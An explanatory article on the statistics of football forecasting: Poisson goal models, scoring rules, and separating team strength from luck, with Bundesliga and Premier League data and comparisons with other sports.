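# How far past and current-season information can predict football results, and where prediction stops

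## What a football forecast predicts and how it is scored

Football forecasting means estimating, before a match or season begins, how likely each possible result is. Bookmakers use forecasts to set their odds, clubs use them to plan, and statisticians have made them for decades because football produces many results under nearly fixed rules. A forecast for one match usually consists of three probabilities, such as 60% for a home win, 30% for a draw and 10% for an away win.

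A football result depends partly on team strength and partly on luck, so a good team can hit the post three times and lose. Forecasters estimate strength from last season's results, the players' transfer values and the matches played so far this season. They cannot estimate luck at all, so even someone who knew every team's strength exactly would often be wrong. Andreas Heuer and Oliver Rubner of the University of Münster worked out much of the theory from the results of the Bundesliga, Germany's top division.

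### The league season

The big European leagues are double round robins, in which every team plays every other team once at home and once away. The Bundesliga has 18 teams, so each plays 34 matches. The Premier League, England's top division, has 20 teams, so each plays 38 matches, and there are 380 in all. A win earns three points, a draw one and a defeat none, and the team that finishes with the most points is champion. The Premier League ranks teams level on points by goal difference, which is goals scored minus goals conceded.

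This format suits forecasting because every team has faced the same opponents equally often by the end of the season. In the Bundesliga this is already true at halfway, because each return match comes exactly 17 match days after the first meeting.

League membership changes every summer. The bottom three Premier League teams drop to the second division and three others replace them. In the Bundesliga, the bottom two go down automatically and the 16th-placed team plays a two-match tie against the third-placed team of the second division. Wolfsburg lost that tie to Paderborn in May 2026. Each season therefore starts with two or three teams that played weaker opposition the year before, which complicates any method that relies on last season's results. A few points can decide who goes down. In 2025/26, Tottenham survived with 41 points and West Ham went down with 39, a total that would have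 been enough to stay up in 18 of the 31 previous seasons (Heard and Bailer, 2026, *English Premier League*).

Teams also win more often in their own stadium. Over 19 seasons of Serie A, the Italian top division, the home side won 44.1% of matches, the visitors won 29.8%, and 26.2% were draws (Pitcan, 2026, *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*). The crowd, which may sway referees, and the visitors' journey both seem to contribute. Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026), in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, could separate the two effects because clubs played in empty stadiums during the COVID-19 pandemic while visitors still had to travel. They estimated from about 1.2 million club matches that the crowd and travel contribute roughly equally.

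Home advantage has shrunk. In the same data, home teams took about 0.65 more points per match than visitors in the early 2000s, 0.49 more in 2018, 0.36 more in the 2020 season, which was played mostly without crowds, and only 0.39 more in 2025. The share of home wins in the Premier League has also fallen, from a long-run 46% (Giles, *Is the decrease in home wins in the Premier League*) to 42% in the 2025/26 season up to February (Q Radio, *Home advantage is on the wane in the Premier League*).

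In *Fitness, chance, and myths*, Heuer and Rubner (2008) found no statistically relevant sign that any Bundesliga team has a special home strength, so their method gives every home team the same bonus within a season. Team strength can then be defined as the goal difference per match that a team would average against the rest of its league if luck averaged out, with home advantage removed.

### Match, half-season, final table

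A football forecast can predict a single match, a team's total over part of a season, such as the second half, or the final table. Each uses the same knowledge of the teams, but luck affects them to different degrees.

One deflected shot can change the result of a single match. Over the 17 matches of a Bundesliga half-season, much of the luck cancels out, so a team's goal difference in the second half of the season is a better test of an estimate of its strength than a single result. Heuer and Rubner mostly work this way, measuring how well a team's performance before the winter break predicts its performance afterwards.

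A team's final position is harder to calculate with a formula because it also depends on every other team's results, so forecasters simulate the rest of the season. They draw a random score for each remaining match according to its probabilities, add up the points, rank the teams, and repeat this thousands of times. Pitcan did this for the Italian club Fiorentina from 1 March 2026, when it was 16th with 24 points and had 12 matches left. Across 20,000 simulations, the club averaged 41.4 points and avoided relegation in 96.4% of them. It finished 15th with 42 points, though one club in one season is weak evidence for the method.

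A simulation's forecast depends heavily on which past results it uses. Nguyen (2021), in *Poisson Modeling and Predicting English Premier League Goal Scoring*, simulated the 2018/19 season 10,000 times from different periods of past results. Manchester City, the eventual champions, won the title in 7% of the runs when all seasons since 1992 counted equally, and in 42% when only the 2010s counted. Every football forecaster has to decide how much weight to give old results.

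Researchers judge a forecast table by comparing it with the real one. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) lists the usual measures: the average error in points, the average error in rank, and the agreement between the two rankings.

### Goals as a Poisson process

Most forecasts of a match start from goals. The usual assumption is that goals arrive like calls at a quiet switchboard, at a steady average rate and independently of one another. Mathematicians call this a Poisson process. If a team's scoring rate is λ goals per match, meaning the number it would average if the same match could be repeated endlessly, then the probability that it scores exactly *x* goals is

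P(x) = e^(−λ) · λ^x / x!

where e is about 2.718 and x! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to x (with 0! equal to 1). Heuer, Müller and Rubner (2010), in *Soccer*, offer a homelier picture. Both teams throw dice, a six is a goal, and their strengths fix the number of throws before kick-off. A team with nine throws would average 1.5 goals.

The assumption fits real scores well. Nguyen took Manchester United's 1,038 Premier League matches up to 2019, in which the team averaged 1.92 goals. From that average alone, the formula gives 153 matches in which United failed to score and 133 in which they scored four or more; the real counts were 158 and 134. Across a whole league, the counts spread more widely than one Poisson curve allows. Heuer and colleagues showed that differences in strength between teams are enough to explain this, though some researchers took it as a sign that scoring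 one goal makes a team more likely to score another. Once Heuer and colleagues gave each team in each match its own scoring rate, the calculated distribution agreed with the Bundesliga's up to eight goals.

A steady scoring rate is a simplification, and *How does the past of a soccer match influence its future?* (Heuer and Rubner, 2012) presents tests for departures from it. Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimate that a team one goal ahead scores at about 20% below its normal rate and its opponent at about 20% above, but including this effect barely improved their forecasts. Draws are also slightly more common than the simple model implies.

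Turning two scoring rates into a forecast takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose two equal teams meet on neutral ground, each with a rate of 1.43. The formula gives each team a 23.9% chance of scoring no goals, 34.2% of scoring one, 24.5% of two, 11.7% of three, and small chances of more. If the teams score independently, the probability of any exact score is the product of the two separate probabilities, so 0–0 has a chance of 0.239 × 0.239, or 5.7%. In the same way 1–1 comes to 11.7%, 2–2 to 6.0% and 3–3 to 1.4%. Adding the tiny chances of higher draws brings the total to 25%. The other 75% splits evenly, which makes the forecast 37.5% for one team, 25% for the draw and 37.5% for the other. (The Skellam distribution, a formula for the difference between two Poisson counts, gives the same answer in one step.)

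Heuer and colleagues found that the expected goal difference is the difference between the two teams' strengths plus the home bonus. If one team is half a goal stronger and the total stays at 2.86, the scoring rates on neutral ground become 1.68 and 1.18. The same calculation then gives the stronger team a 49% chance of winning, 24% of drawing and 27% of losing, although half a goal is a large gap over a season. Even Chelsea at home to Huddersfield, for which Nguyen's simulation used rates of 1.97 and 0.63, has a 69% chance of winning, 20% of drawing and 11% of losing.

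The chance of a draw depends on the total number of expected goals as well as the gap between the two teams' expected goals. Shelopugin and Sirotkin put it at 29.1% when each team is expected to score 1.1 goals and 23.4% when each is expected to score 1.6.

### Variance, standard deviation and correlation

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. It is the average of the squared distances from that average. A team with goal differences of +2, 0, −1 and +3 in four matches has an average of +1, distances of 1, 1, 2 and 2, and a variance of (1 + 1 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. Squaring the distances is useful because the variance of a sum or difference of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its average, so in the even match above, luck alone gives the goal difference a variance of 1.43 + 1.43 = 2.86.

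The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so here it is measured in goals. For the even match it is about 1.7 goals, so a two-goal win between equal teams is not unusual. Over 17 such matches, the variance of the total goal difference is 17 × 2.86, or about 49, and the standard deviation is 7 goals. A team exactly as good as its opponents can quite easily finish a half-season with a goal difference of +7 or −7.

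Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the pairs of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling straight line. It equals the average product of each pair's distances from their respective averages, divided by both standard deviations. Heuer and Rubner correlated Bundesliga teams' goal differences in the first half of the season with those in the second and got 0.55. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that a straight-line forecast accounts for, so first-half goal differences account for about 30% of the variance in second-half goal differences.

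### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy, the simplest score, is the share of matches in which the result with the highest forecast probability happened. One defect is that it treats a 51% favourite the same as a 90% favourite. Another is that a draw is almost never the most likely result. In the Poisson model, a draw between equal teams is the most likely result only when each team is expected to score fewer than about 0.9 goals.

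For one match, log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the result that happened. A forecaster's log loss is the average over all matches. The score for a match ranges from 0, if the forecast gave the actual result a probability of 1, to infinity, if it gave that result a probability of 0.

The ranked probability score (RPS) treats football results as ordered, with the draw in the middle. For three outcomes, it is half the sum of the squared errors in the home-win and away-win probabilities. Each error is the difference between the forecast probability and 1 if that result happened, or 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better for both log loss and RPS.

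The forecast of 60% home win, 30% draw and 10% away win scores as follows.

| Result | Accuracy | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1 | 0.511 | 0.085 |
| Draw | 0 | 1.204 | 0.185 |
| Away win | 0 | 2.303 | 0.585 |

Researchers disagree about whether a score should account for the order of the outcomes. Constantinou and Fenton argue in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules for assessing probabilistic football forecasting* that it must. After a home win, the forecast above and one of 60%, 10% and 30% both have a log loss of 0.511, but the RPS is 0.085 for the first and 0.125 for the second, which gave an away win a higher probability. Constantinou and Fenton also prefer a forecast of 50%, 45% and 5% to one of 55%, 10% and 35% after a home win, even though the second gave the home win a higher probability.

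Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that one result cannot show which forecast was better. If the true chances were 90%, 10% and 0%, a forecaster who wrongly said 100% for the home team would still look superior nine times out of ten. A score should favour the true probabilities on average over many matches, a property called propriety. Log loss and RPS both have it. In the paper's two simulation experiments, log loss found the better forecaster sooner. Wheatcroft's argument seems the stronger one, but RPS remains the custom in football, and recent work such as *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) reports both.

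Published scores are not always directly comparable because the formulas vary. Shelopugin and Sirotkin treat each match as three yes-or-no questions and average the three losses, which turns the 0.511 in the table into 0.324. Wheatcroft leaves out the division by two in the RPS, which doubles the values.

A forecast's accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. Always predicting a home win is a better baseline than the one-in-three chance of guessing among three results, because anyone can do it and it is right in 44.1% of matches over the 19 Serie A seasons. Pitcan acknowledges using the one-in-three baseline in an earlier study, which compared 53.0% accuracy with 33%, so much of the apparent skill was only home advantage. In the same study, the best method for identifying away wins was right 72.9% of the time, but never predicting an away win would have been right 72.5% of the time.

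A forecast should be compared with the base rate, which is how often each result occurred in earlier matches of the same league. Those matches have to be recent because the rates change. Home teams won 47.5% of Serie A matches between 2007 and 2013 but 40.2% between 2023 and 2026, so a forecaster who was right 50% of the time would have beaten always picking the home team by 2.5 percentage points in the earlier period and by almost 10 in the later one.

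## Separating team strength from luck in past results

It is hard to tell how much of a single team's record was luck. Statisticians can learn more from the records of a whole league by measuring how much of the spread between teams disappears as they play more matches and how much remains. This works because luck averages out over many matches, while differences in strength do not.

### Strength plus luck

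Let D be a team's average goal difference per match after N matches, with home advantage removed. It has two parts:

D = S + E

S is the team's strength, which is the same in every match, and E is its average luck over the N matches. If luck is independent from match to match and has variance b in a single match, the total luck over N matches has variance N × b. Dividing the total by N to get the average divides the variance by N², so E has variance b/N.

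Across the league, strength and luck both average zero, so the variance of D is the average of (S + E)², or of S² + 2SE + E². The middle term averages zero as long as strong teams are no luckier than weak ones. What remains is

variance of D = σ² + b/N

where σ² is the informative variance and b/N is the random variance. Only the random variance shrinks as the season goes on.

Plotted against 1/N, this variance follows a straight line with slope b. The line's height at 1/N = 0, which represents an endless season, is σ². Two points are enough to find both values. Suppose the variance between teams is 0.518 after 10 matches and 0.304 after 34. Then 1/N has fallen by 0.0706 and the variance by 0.214, so the slope is 0.214 / 0.0706, or 3.03. Luck accounts for 3.03 / 34 = 0.089 of the variance after 34 matches, and the remaining 0.215 is σ², the variance due to team strength.

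These numbers come from the line that Heuer and Rubner fitted to the Bundesliga seasons from 1987/88 to 2007/08. They left out 1991/92, when the league had 20 teams, and they started in 1987 because earlier seasons had more goals. They averaged over every run of N successive matches, wherever in the season it began, and used only even values of N to limit the effect of home advantage. The variances lay on a straight line:

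variance of D = 0.215 + 3.03/N

If team strengths had drifted during the season, the line would have curved. The square root of 0.215 is 0.46, so a typical team is about half a goal per match better or worse than average, or 16 goals over a 34-match season. Luck typically adds or removes 10 goals over a season.

After one match, luck accounts for about 95% of the variance between teams. Luck and strength contribute equally after about 14 matches (3.03 / 0.215), and luck still accounts for 30% after 34.

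The slope also contains something other than luck, because a team's early record depends on whom it has played. Heuer (2020), in *From identification of random contributions to determination of the optimum forecast*, worked this into the formula. After one match the variance contains σ² twice, once for the team and once for its opponent. The opponents' contribution fades as a team meets more of the league, and the full formula is σ² + (σ² + δ²)/N, where δ² is the variance of luck alone. This is still a straight line with the same end point. Taking 0.215 off the slope of 3.03 leaves about 2.8 for luck, which is close to the 2.86 that the Poisson model gives for a match with 1.43 expected goals per team, the Bundesliga average between 1995 and 2008. The two estimates use quite different information, so their agreement is good evidence that the method really does isolate luck. (Heuer's own fit,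 to the seasons from 2005/06 to 2016/17, gave 0.34 for strength and 2.71 for luck.)

### Goal difference or points

The same fit for points per match gives a variance of 0.08 + 1.7/N. Luck and strength contribute equally to it only after about 22 matches, and luck still makes up 36% of the variance at the end of the season (38% if calculated from the rounded coefficients). Luck therefore affects the final table more when teams are ranked by points than by goal difference.

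Points don't reflect the margin of victory. A 1–0 win and a 6–0 win both earn three points, but one lucky goal is often enough to win 1–0, while a team that wins 6–0 is almost certainly much better than its opponent.

Heuer and Rubner compared points and goal difference by correlating each measure between the two halves of a season. A measure that contains less luck should correlate more strongly. The correlation was 0.49 for points and 0.55 for goal difference, each with an error of about 0.035. Although those ranges overlap, the two correlations rise and fall together from season to season, so the difference of 0.06 has an error of only 0.015. First-half goal difference also predicted second-half points better than first-half points did. Adding points to goal difference improved the correlation by only about 0.001, so points provide almost no further information about a team's strength.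 The share of matches that a team won by exactly two goals, which should be a poor measure, had a correlation of only 0.19.

The number of points for a win matters much less than the goals that any points system ignores. The Bundesliga moved from two points to three in 1995/96, and Heuer and Rubner got nearly the same correlation under both rules. *Ranking by points and ordinal models* (2026) compares league tables with the order of skill that a statistical model estimates from wins, draws and defeats. In a double round robin, the two-point rule reproduces the model's order exactly, and the three-point rule comes very close, at 0.952 to 0.965 on Kendall's scale, where 1 means identical rankings.

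### Regression to the mean

The correlation of 0.55 follows from the variance formula. A team's two half-seasons share its strength but not its luck, so the correlation between the halves should equal the share of variance due to strength after 17 matches, which is 0.215 / (0.215 + 3.03/17), or 0.55.

Teams that do well in the first half of a season usually do well in the second half too, but less so. Heuer and Rubner found that a team's goal difference in the second half was, on average, 0.53 times its goal difference in the first. Teams at the top at Christmas are mostly strong, but they have also had better than average luck, which does not continue. Teams at the bottom have had worse than average luck, so their results tend to improve. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens without any change in the teams.

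In *Usefulness of Dismissing and Changing the Coach in Professional Soccer*, Heuer, Müller and colleagues (2011) studied 154 mid-season dismissals in the Bundesliga up to 2009. The teams' average goal difference improved from −0.54 per match before the dismissal to −0.26 in the ten matches after it. For each dismissal, the researchers also found about 100 cases of teams with an equally bad record at the same stage of a season, whether or not those teams later changed their coach. These control teams improved almost as much, from −0.54 to −0.29, so roughly half of the bad record had been bad luck. The gap between the groups was 0.03 goals per match, with an error of 0.044, so the new coaches had no measurable effect. Some earlier studies had compared the dismissals only with clubs that kept their coach. This biases the comparison against new coaches, because clubs that go on losing tend to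 sack their coach and so drop out of the comparison.

### Estimating one team's strength

A forecaster who sees a record D wants the best estimate of the strength S behind it. The estimate is a × D, where a is the slope of the straight line that best predicts S from D. The slope of such a line is the covariance of the two quantities (the average product of their distances from their means) divided by the variance of D. Since D is S plus unrelated luck, its covariance with S is simply σ². Therefore

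a = σ² / (σ² + b/N) = N / (N + b/σ²)

For goal difference in the Bundesliga, b/σ² is about 14, so a = N / (N + 14). Statisticians call a the shrinkage factor because multiplying by it pulls every record towards the league average of zero.

A team with a goal difference of +34 after 34 matches has a record of +1 per match. Multiplying this by the factor a, which is 34/48 or 0.71, gives an estimated strength of 0.71 goals per match. The remaining variance is σ² × (1 − a), a standard deviation of 0.25, so the team's true strength is probably between about 0.45 and 0.95. If the team had +17 after 17 matches, its record would also be +1 per match, but the factor would be 0.55 and its expected goal difference for the second half of the season would be about +9. A team with +10 after five matches has a record of +2 per match, but its factor is only 5/19, or 0.26, so its estimated strength is 0.53.

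The formula is equivalent to adding 14 drawn matches to the team's record, however many real matches it has played. Baseball analysts use the same method. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) reproduces the analyst Phil Birnbaum's account of a rule due to Tom Tango, which estimates a baseball team's talent by adding 37 wins and 37 defeats to its record. A team with 100 wins and 62 defeats becomes 137 and 99, a winning share of 0.581, which corresponds to 94 wins in a 162-game season. Birnbaum doubted that the same 74 games could be right after 8 games as well as after 162, but when he did the algebra he found that they were.

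A reader's comment under the article explains this most clearly. The forecaster has two estimates of the team's strength, its own record and the league average. The error variance of the record is b/N after N matches, so it falls with every match, while that of the league average stays at σ². The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, so the weights are proportional to N and b/σ².

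### How far to trust the final table

If one Bundesliga team finishes with a goal difference 12 better than another's, it is ahead by 0.35 goals per match, which shrinkage reduces to an estimated difference in strength of 0.25. Each team's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.25 × √2, or about 0.36. The estimated difference is then 0.7 standard deviations above zero. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), 24% of cases lie more than 0.7 standard deviations below the average, so Heuer and Rubner conclude that the team with the worse goal difference has about a 24% chance of being the better one. Two teams 10 points apart have the same chance of being in the wrong order.

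A ten-point gap often spans several places in a table, and the decisive gaps are usually smaller. In 2025/26, Tottenham stayed up by finishing two points above West Ham, who went down. Using the Bundesliga coefficients for points, the probability that West Ham were the better team is about 44%. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026) points out that Elo ratings, which come from chess, are estimated with error, so they can give only a probability that one team is better than another.

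Even the champion may not have been the best team. *Understanding uncertainty* (2008), in the mathematics magazine Plus, simulated the 2006/07 Premier League season as if it had continued indefinitely. Manchester United, who won the title, had a 53% probability of being the best team, and Chelsea had 31%. The three relegated teams, Watford, Charlton and Sheffield United, had probabilities of 77%, 47% and 30% of truly being among the three worst. Wigan and Fulham stayed up, though each had a 28% probability of being in that group. The simulation seems to have used each team's observed average without shrinking it toward the league average, so these figures are probably a little too confident.

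### Where the assumptions fail

Splitting the variance needs no particular distribution of strengths, but the 24% and the claim that a × D is the best possible estimate both assume a normal distribution. Strengths in the Bundesliga follow one only roughly. Heuer and Rubner found an extra bulge at the top of the distribution of goal differences, which corresponds to two or three exceptionally strong teams per season. The formula probably shrinks these teams' records too much, because it attributes too much of their success to luck. Heuer and Rubner kept the normal distribution because the relation between the first and second halves of the season was close to a straight line anyway. The error seems small on average, but it is likely to be largest for the title favourites.

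The same thing distorts the middle of the table in the other direction. In *Luck is Hard to Beat*, Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017) asked how many teams one has to remove from a league before the results among the rest look like chance. They removed the team furthest from the average, recalculated the table without its matches, and repeated this until the spread in points was within the range that simulated leagues of equal teams usually produce. Between 2007 and 2016, they had to remove an average of 3.2 of the 20 teams in Spain and 4.9 in England. In Spain, the removed teams included Real Madrid in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine. The procedure somewhat exaggerates how equal the remaining teams are, because the team furthest from the average has usually had extreme luck as well, and real differences are harder to detect in a smaller league. Still, if a few giants account for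 much of σ², the teams in the middle are closer together than 0.215 implies, and a forecaster should add more than 14 drawn matches to their records.

The assumption that luck is equally large for all teams holds up better. Results in the second half of the season scattered around the prediction by about the same amount whatever a team had done in the first half. In a Poisson model, the size of luck depends on the number of goals in a match. Heuer and Rubner estimate that, with chance removed, the total number of goals in a team's matches over a season varies between teams by only about 6 around an average of 97.

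Separating strength from luck also assumes that luck is independent from match to match. In the Algerian first division of 2014/15, the variance in points was only about a third of what equal teams and pure chance would produce, and independent luck would hardly ever make it that low. Aoki and colleagues mention offsetting effects during a season and collusion between teams as possible causes of such low variance, but could not say what happened in Algeria, where the authorities suspended the league for a time after a player's death.

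### Other leagues and other sports

Heuer and Rubner also estimated the spread in goals scored and conceded in the Premier League from 1996/97 to 2006/07. Combining their figures in the same way as for the Bundesliga gives a variance of 0.25 + 2.80/N for goal difference per match after N matches. Luck and strength contribute equally to this variance after 11 matches, and luck makes up 23% of it after 38. Teams differed more in strength than in Germany, mainly because good attacks and good defences went together more often, with a correlation of 0.85 in the Premier League and 0.71 in the Bundesliga.

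A single final table is enough to estimate how much of the variation in points is due to luck. The method divides the variance that a league of equal teams would have by the actual variance. For 2006/07, *Plus* assumed the usual shares of results, 48% home wins, 26% draws and 26% away wins. With these, a team's points have a variance of 1.69 in a home match and 1.52 in an away match, which adds up to 61 over 19 home and 19 away matches. The actual variance was 238.7, so luck accounted for about a quarter of it. *European Football*, on the Cambridge website Understanding Uncertainty, puts luck at 21% for the Premier League in 2008/09. By contrast, all the teams in the Scottish Second Division of 2002/03 finished between 36 and 59 points, and the table was consistent with luck alone.

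One season gives only a rough answer, because the variance of 20 numbers is uncertain by about a third, so the difference between 21% and 25% means nothing. Averages over many seasons are more reliable. Aoki and colleagues applied the shortcut to seasons from 2007 to 2016 and found that luck contributed about 23% of the variance in the Premier League, 20% in Spain and 37% in Brazil. In 7% of 631 football seasons worldwide, the final table was indistinguishable from pure chance. The figure was 18% for handball, perhaps because handball leagues contain more evenly matched teams. Aoki and colleagues attribute it to a scarcity of goals, which cannot be right, since handball teams usually score more than 20 each.

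A percentage measured at the end of the season also depends on the season's length. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) warn in *How often does the best team win?* against comparing win shares between American football, with 16 games per team at the time, and baseball, with 162. The number of matches after which luck and strength contribute equally to the variance is a fairer measure. The table gives this number for the Bundesliga, the Premier League and three other competitions. One of these is England's top rugby division, for which *The Relative Importance of Ability, Luck and Motivation in Team Sports* (2021) put the variance of luck at 0.0114 out of a total of 0.0380.

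| League and measure | Matches per team | Luck's share at the end | Matches until luck and strength are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesliga, goal difference | 34 | 30% | 14 |
| Bundesliga, points | 34 | 36% | 22 |
| Premier League, goal difference | 38 | 23% | 11 |
| Premier League 2006/07, points | 38 | 26% | 13 |
| English rugby, wins | 22 | 30% | 9 |
| Major League Baseball, wins | 162 | 31% | 74 |
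| NBA basketball, wins | 82 | under 5% | under 5 |

Baseball needs more than five times as many matches as the Bundesliga, with Bundesliga strength measured by goal difference, before strength counts for as much as luck. Basketball needs very few. Other methods give a similar ranking. Lopez and colleagues treated betting odds as the true chances in each game and found the widest spread of strength in basketball, while games in baseball and ice hockey were closest to a coin toss. *Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared teams' win shares in the two halves of a season and also placed basketball nearest to pure skill and ice hockey nearest to luck among the four big American sports. When both halves have the same spread, the paper's index equals the informative share of the variance over the whole season. The Bundesliga's correlation of 0.55 would give an index of 0.71, equal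 to the shrinkage factor after 34 matches.

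## Which match statistics reveal strength best

Goals decide matches, but they are too rare to be a good measure of team strength. *A Goal Scoring Probability Model for Shots* (Anzer and Bauer, 2021) reports that about 10% of shots and 1% of attacks end in a goal. With so few goals, a couple of deflections can distort a team's record for weeks. More frequent events, such as shots and passes, are less affected by luck. But they help a forecaster only if the teams that produce more of them also have better goal differences in the long run.

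### Counting attempts

Heuer and Rubner (2014), in *Optimizing the Prediction Process*, explain the advantage with a coin-tossing tournament. Each team tosses a coin M times per round, and each toss lands heads with probability p. The forecaster tries to predict how many heads a team will get in the next round. The tosses represent chances and the heads represent goals.

Suppose the forecaster knows only the number of heads in the first round and predicts the same number again. The number of heads in M independent tosses has a variance of Mp(1 − p), so the error, which is the difference between two such numbers, has a variance of 2Mp(1 − p). A forecaster who knows M and p can predict pM instead. Luck in the first round doesn't affect this forecast, so the variance of its error is Mp(1 − p).

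For example, if a team has 96 chances in each half of the season, about the Bundesliga average, and converts a quarter of them, a forecast based on chances is 24 goals for the second half. Its error variance is 96 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 18, or a standard deviation of 4.2 goals. A forecast based on first-half goals has an error variance of 36, or a standard deviation of 6 goals.

The real advantage is smaller, because a sensible forecaster would shrink the first-half goals towards the league average, and because in football the number of chances also depends on luck. The argument also assumes that all teams have the same p, which would make p easy to estimate from every chance in the league.

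### Chances for goals in the Bundesliga

Journalists at *kicker* have counted every Bundesliga team's scoring chances since 1995/96. A team has about 5.6 per match and converts 24% of them. Heuer and Rubner tested these counts on the 16 seasons up to 2010/11. They subtracted the chances a team allowed in the first half of the season from the chances it had, removed home advantage, and correlated this difference with the team's goal difference in the second half.

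First-half chances had a correlation of 0.65 with second-half goal difference, compared with 0.56 for first-half goal difference. Even perfect knowledge of every team's strength would give only 0.73, because nobody can predict the luck in the second half. In terms of variance explained, the squares of these correlations, first-half goals account for 31%, chances for 42%, and perfect knowledge would account for 53%. Using chances instead of goals therefore closes half of the gap in explained variance between a forecast from goals and the best possible forecast.

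A team's chances over ten matches are as informative about its strength as its goals over about 21 matches. For the difference in chances, Heuer and Rubner found an informative variance of 2.66 and a random variance of 14.2 in a single match. By the variance formula, luck and strength contribute equally after 14.2 / 2.66, or 5.3 matches. For first-half goal difference in the same seasons, this takes 11.1 matches. After 17 matches, an estimate of a team's strength has a typical error of 0.22 goals per match if it uses chances and 0.30 if it uses goals.

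In theory, the gain should be even larger. If every team converted exactly a quarter of its chances and chances followed a Poisson process, three quarters of the luck in goals would come from conversion, and one match of chances would be as informative as four matches of goals. The actual gain is about half as large, partly because better teams convert slightly more of their chances, which chance counts don't reflect. The counts also vary more from match to match than a Poisson process would. Their random variance is 14.2, while a Poisson process would have a variance of about 11, the average number of chances in a match for both teams combined.

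### Conversion rates are mostly luck

Over a single season, some Bundesliga teams converted about 15% of their chances into goals and others about 35%. If these differences lasted, chance counts would predict future goals poorly.

Heuer and Rubner separated strength from luck in conversion rates with the same method they had used for goal difference. The variance of the rates was 0.0012 after a full season, but only 0.0002 of it would remain in the long run, so about five sixths of it is luck. The observed rates have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and the lasting differences have one of about 1.4.

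A team has about 190 chances in a season. If it converts each with probability 0.24, luck alone gives its conversion rate a variance of 0.24 × 0.76 / 190, or 0.0010, the same as the variance that Heuer and Rubner attribute to chance. Luck can also explain the extreme rates. Three standard deviations either side of 24% is a range of about 14% to 34%, and about one of the 288 team records in 16 seasons should fall outside it by chance.

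A forecaster should therefore expect a team that converted 35% of its chances last season to convert about 26% this season, because only a sixth of its 11-point advantage over the average is likely to last. The lasting variance is uncertain, though, estimated at 0.00017 with an error of 0.00010 in an earlier draft of the paper, *Towards the perfect prediction of soccer matches* (2012). The draft gives almost the same figure for the share of chances that a team's opponents convert, so a team whose opponents convert few chances has mostly been lucky too.

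Studies of individual players give similar results. Pipping-Gamón, Feng and Sabin (2025), in *Beyond Expected Goals*, compared players' goals with the number expected from the quality of their shots, using three Premier League seasons from 2022/23. The difference had a correlation of only 0.12 from one season to the next, compared with 0.63 for the difference between a player's shots and the number a model would expect from the positions of the ball and the other players. Getting into position to shoot is a lasting skill, but a lasting skill in finishing is hard to detect.

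Players may still differ in finishing skill. Davis and Robberechts (2024) argue in *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability* that a player takes too few shots in a season for a small difference in skill to show. Even Lionel Messi has scored only about 25% more goals over his career than expected from his shots. One such player has a smaller effect on his team's conversion rate, because his teammates also shoot.

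### Comparing statistics on one scale

A statistic's correlation with second-half results understates how well it reveals strength, because those results also depend on luck. *Identification of relevant performance indicators in round-robin tournaments* (Heuer, 2020) corrects for this luck to get the correlation with strength itself. The correlation between goal differences in the two halves of a season is the square of the correlation between strength and either half's goal difference. So if the two halves correlate at 0.67, each correlates with strength at √0.67, or 0.82. Dividing any other statistic's correlation with second-half goal difference by 0.82 gives its correlation with strength.

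Heuer then splits the result into two factors. The first is the correlation the statistic would have with strength if it were measured over infinitely many matches. The second, the noise factor, is the fraction of that correlation that remains when the statistic comes from only 17 matches. To reduce the error, Heuer divided each season into random halves 500 times instead of using only the actual first and second halves.

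One of the statistics tested was the packing rate, which counts how many opponents a team bypasses with passes and dribbles. If a pass reduces the number of opponents closer to their own goal than the ball from nine to five, it adds four, provided the team still has the ball. A backward pass adds nothing. The average Bundesliga team has a packing rate of 283 per match. The impect rate counts only the six opponents closest to their own goal and averages 40. Both statistics come from the company IMPECT.

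Apart from points, every statistic in the table is a team's own figure minus its opponents' figure.

| Statistic | Bundesliga seasons | Correlation after endless matches | Noise factor | Correlation with strength after 17 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 2005/06–2016/17 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Goals | 2005/06–2016/17 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Chances for goals | 2005/06–2016/17 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
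| Goals | 2015/16–2016/17 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected goals | 2015/16–2016/17 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Chances for goals | 2015/16–2016/17 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Packing rate | 2015/16–2016/17 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Impect rate | 2015/16–2016/17 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Passes | 2009/10–2010/11 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Goals scored without goals conceded correlate with strength at only 0.74, so a statistic should cover both attack and defence.

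Packing has the highest correlation, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from only two seasons, and the error is 0.03 for both packing and chances, so the gap of 0.04 between them could easily be random. Bayern Munich were also far ahead of everyone else in those seasons, with a goal difference of +67 in 2016/17 when the next best was +32. Such a large spread makes strength easier to detect with any statistic, as the higher correlation for goals in these two seasons shows. The lead of chances over goals is much better supported, because it comes from twelve seasons, with errors of 0.01 and 0.02.

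Passes and packing both involve hundreds of events per match, but passes are a much worse guide to a team's strength. A team can make more passes simply by choosing to keep the ball, and a weak team that defends deep against a strong one will make few. Packing counts the opponents a team plays through, and it is hard to raise that number without improving the team. Heuer estimated in a companion paper how much each statistic changes from match to match for reasons other than ordinary luck. This variance was 4,500 for passes, nearly as large as their informative variance of 4,910, but only 430 for packing, compared with an informative variance of 4,230.

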